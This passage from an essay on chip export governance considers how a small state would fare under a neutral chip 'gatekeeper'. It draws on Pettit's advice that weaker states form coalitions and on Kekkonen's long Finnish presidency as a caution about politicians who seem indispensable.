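Even so, the small state might gain from a gatekeeper that treated all countries alike. Neither Washington nor Beijing could use chips to pressure the state, so its diplomats could be blunter with both. A benevolent colonial government offers its subjects the same advantage in their dealings with one another. The gain might be considerable for a state that larger neighbours had bullied for decades.

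Some states would also be in a stronger position than others, because a gatekeeper needs land, electricity and factories, which are all in some state's territory. The Netherlands has ASML, the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips, and Taiwan has the most important factories that use them. If the gatekeeper still needed those machines and factories, the Dutch and Taiwanese governments could speak plainly to it, while the small state has nothing comparable to withhold.

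A dependent state could join forces with others. Pettit recommends that weaker states combine against stronger ones, because strong states may influence even international bodies. A coalition of fifty chip importers would have little to bargain with, but one that included the Netherlands and Taiwan might force the gatekeeper to accept outside review of its refusals. The small state would then need the goodwill of its more important partners, unless the agreement gave every member the same right to appeal.

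Voters in a dependent state would also need to watch their own politicians. A minister who seemed to have influence with the gatekeeper could become very hard to remove. Kekkonen, whom many Finns thought indispensable to good relations with Moscow, was president from 1956 to 1982. In 1973 parliament gave him a new term without an election, and his supporters portrayed the members who objected as the extreme right.
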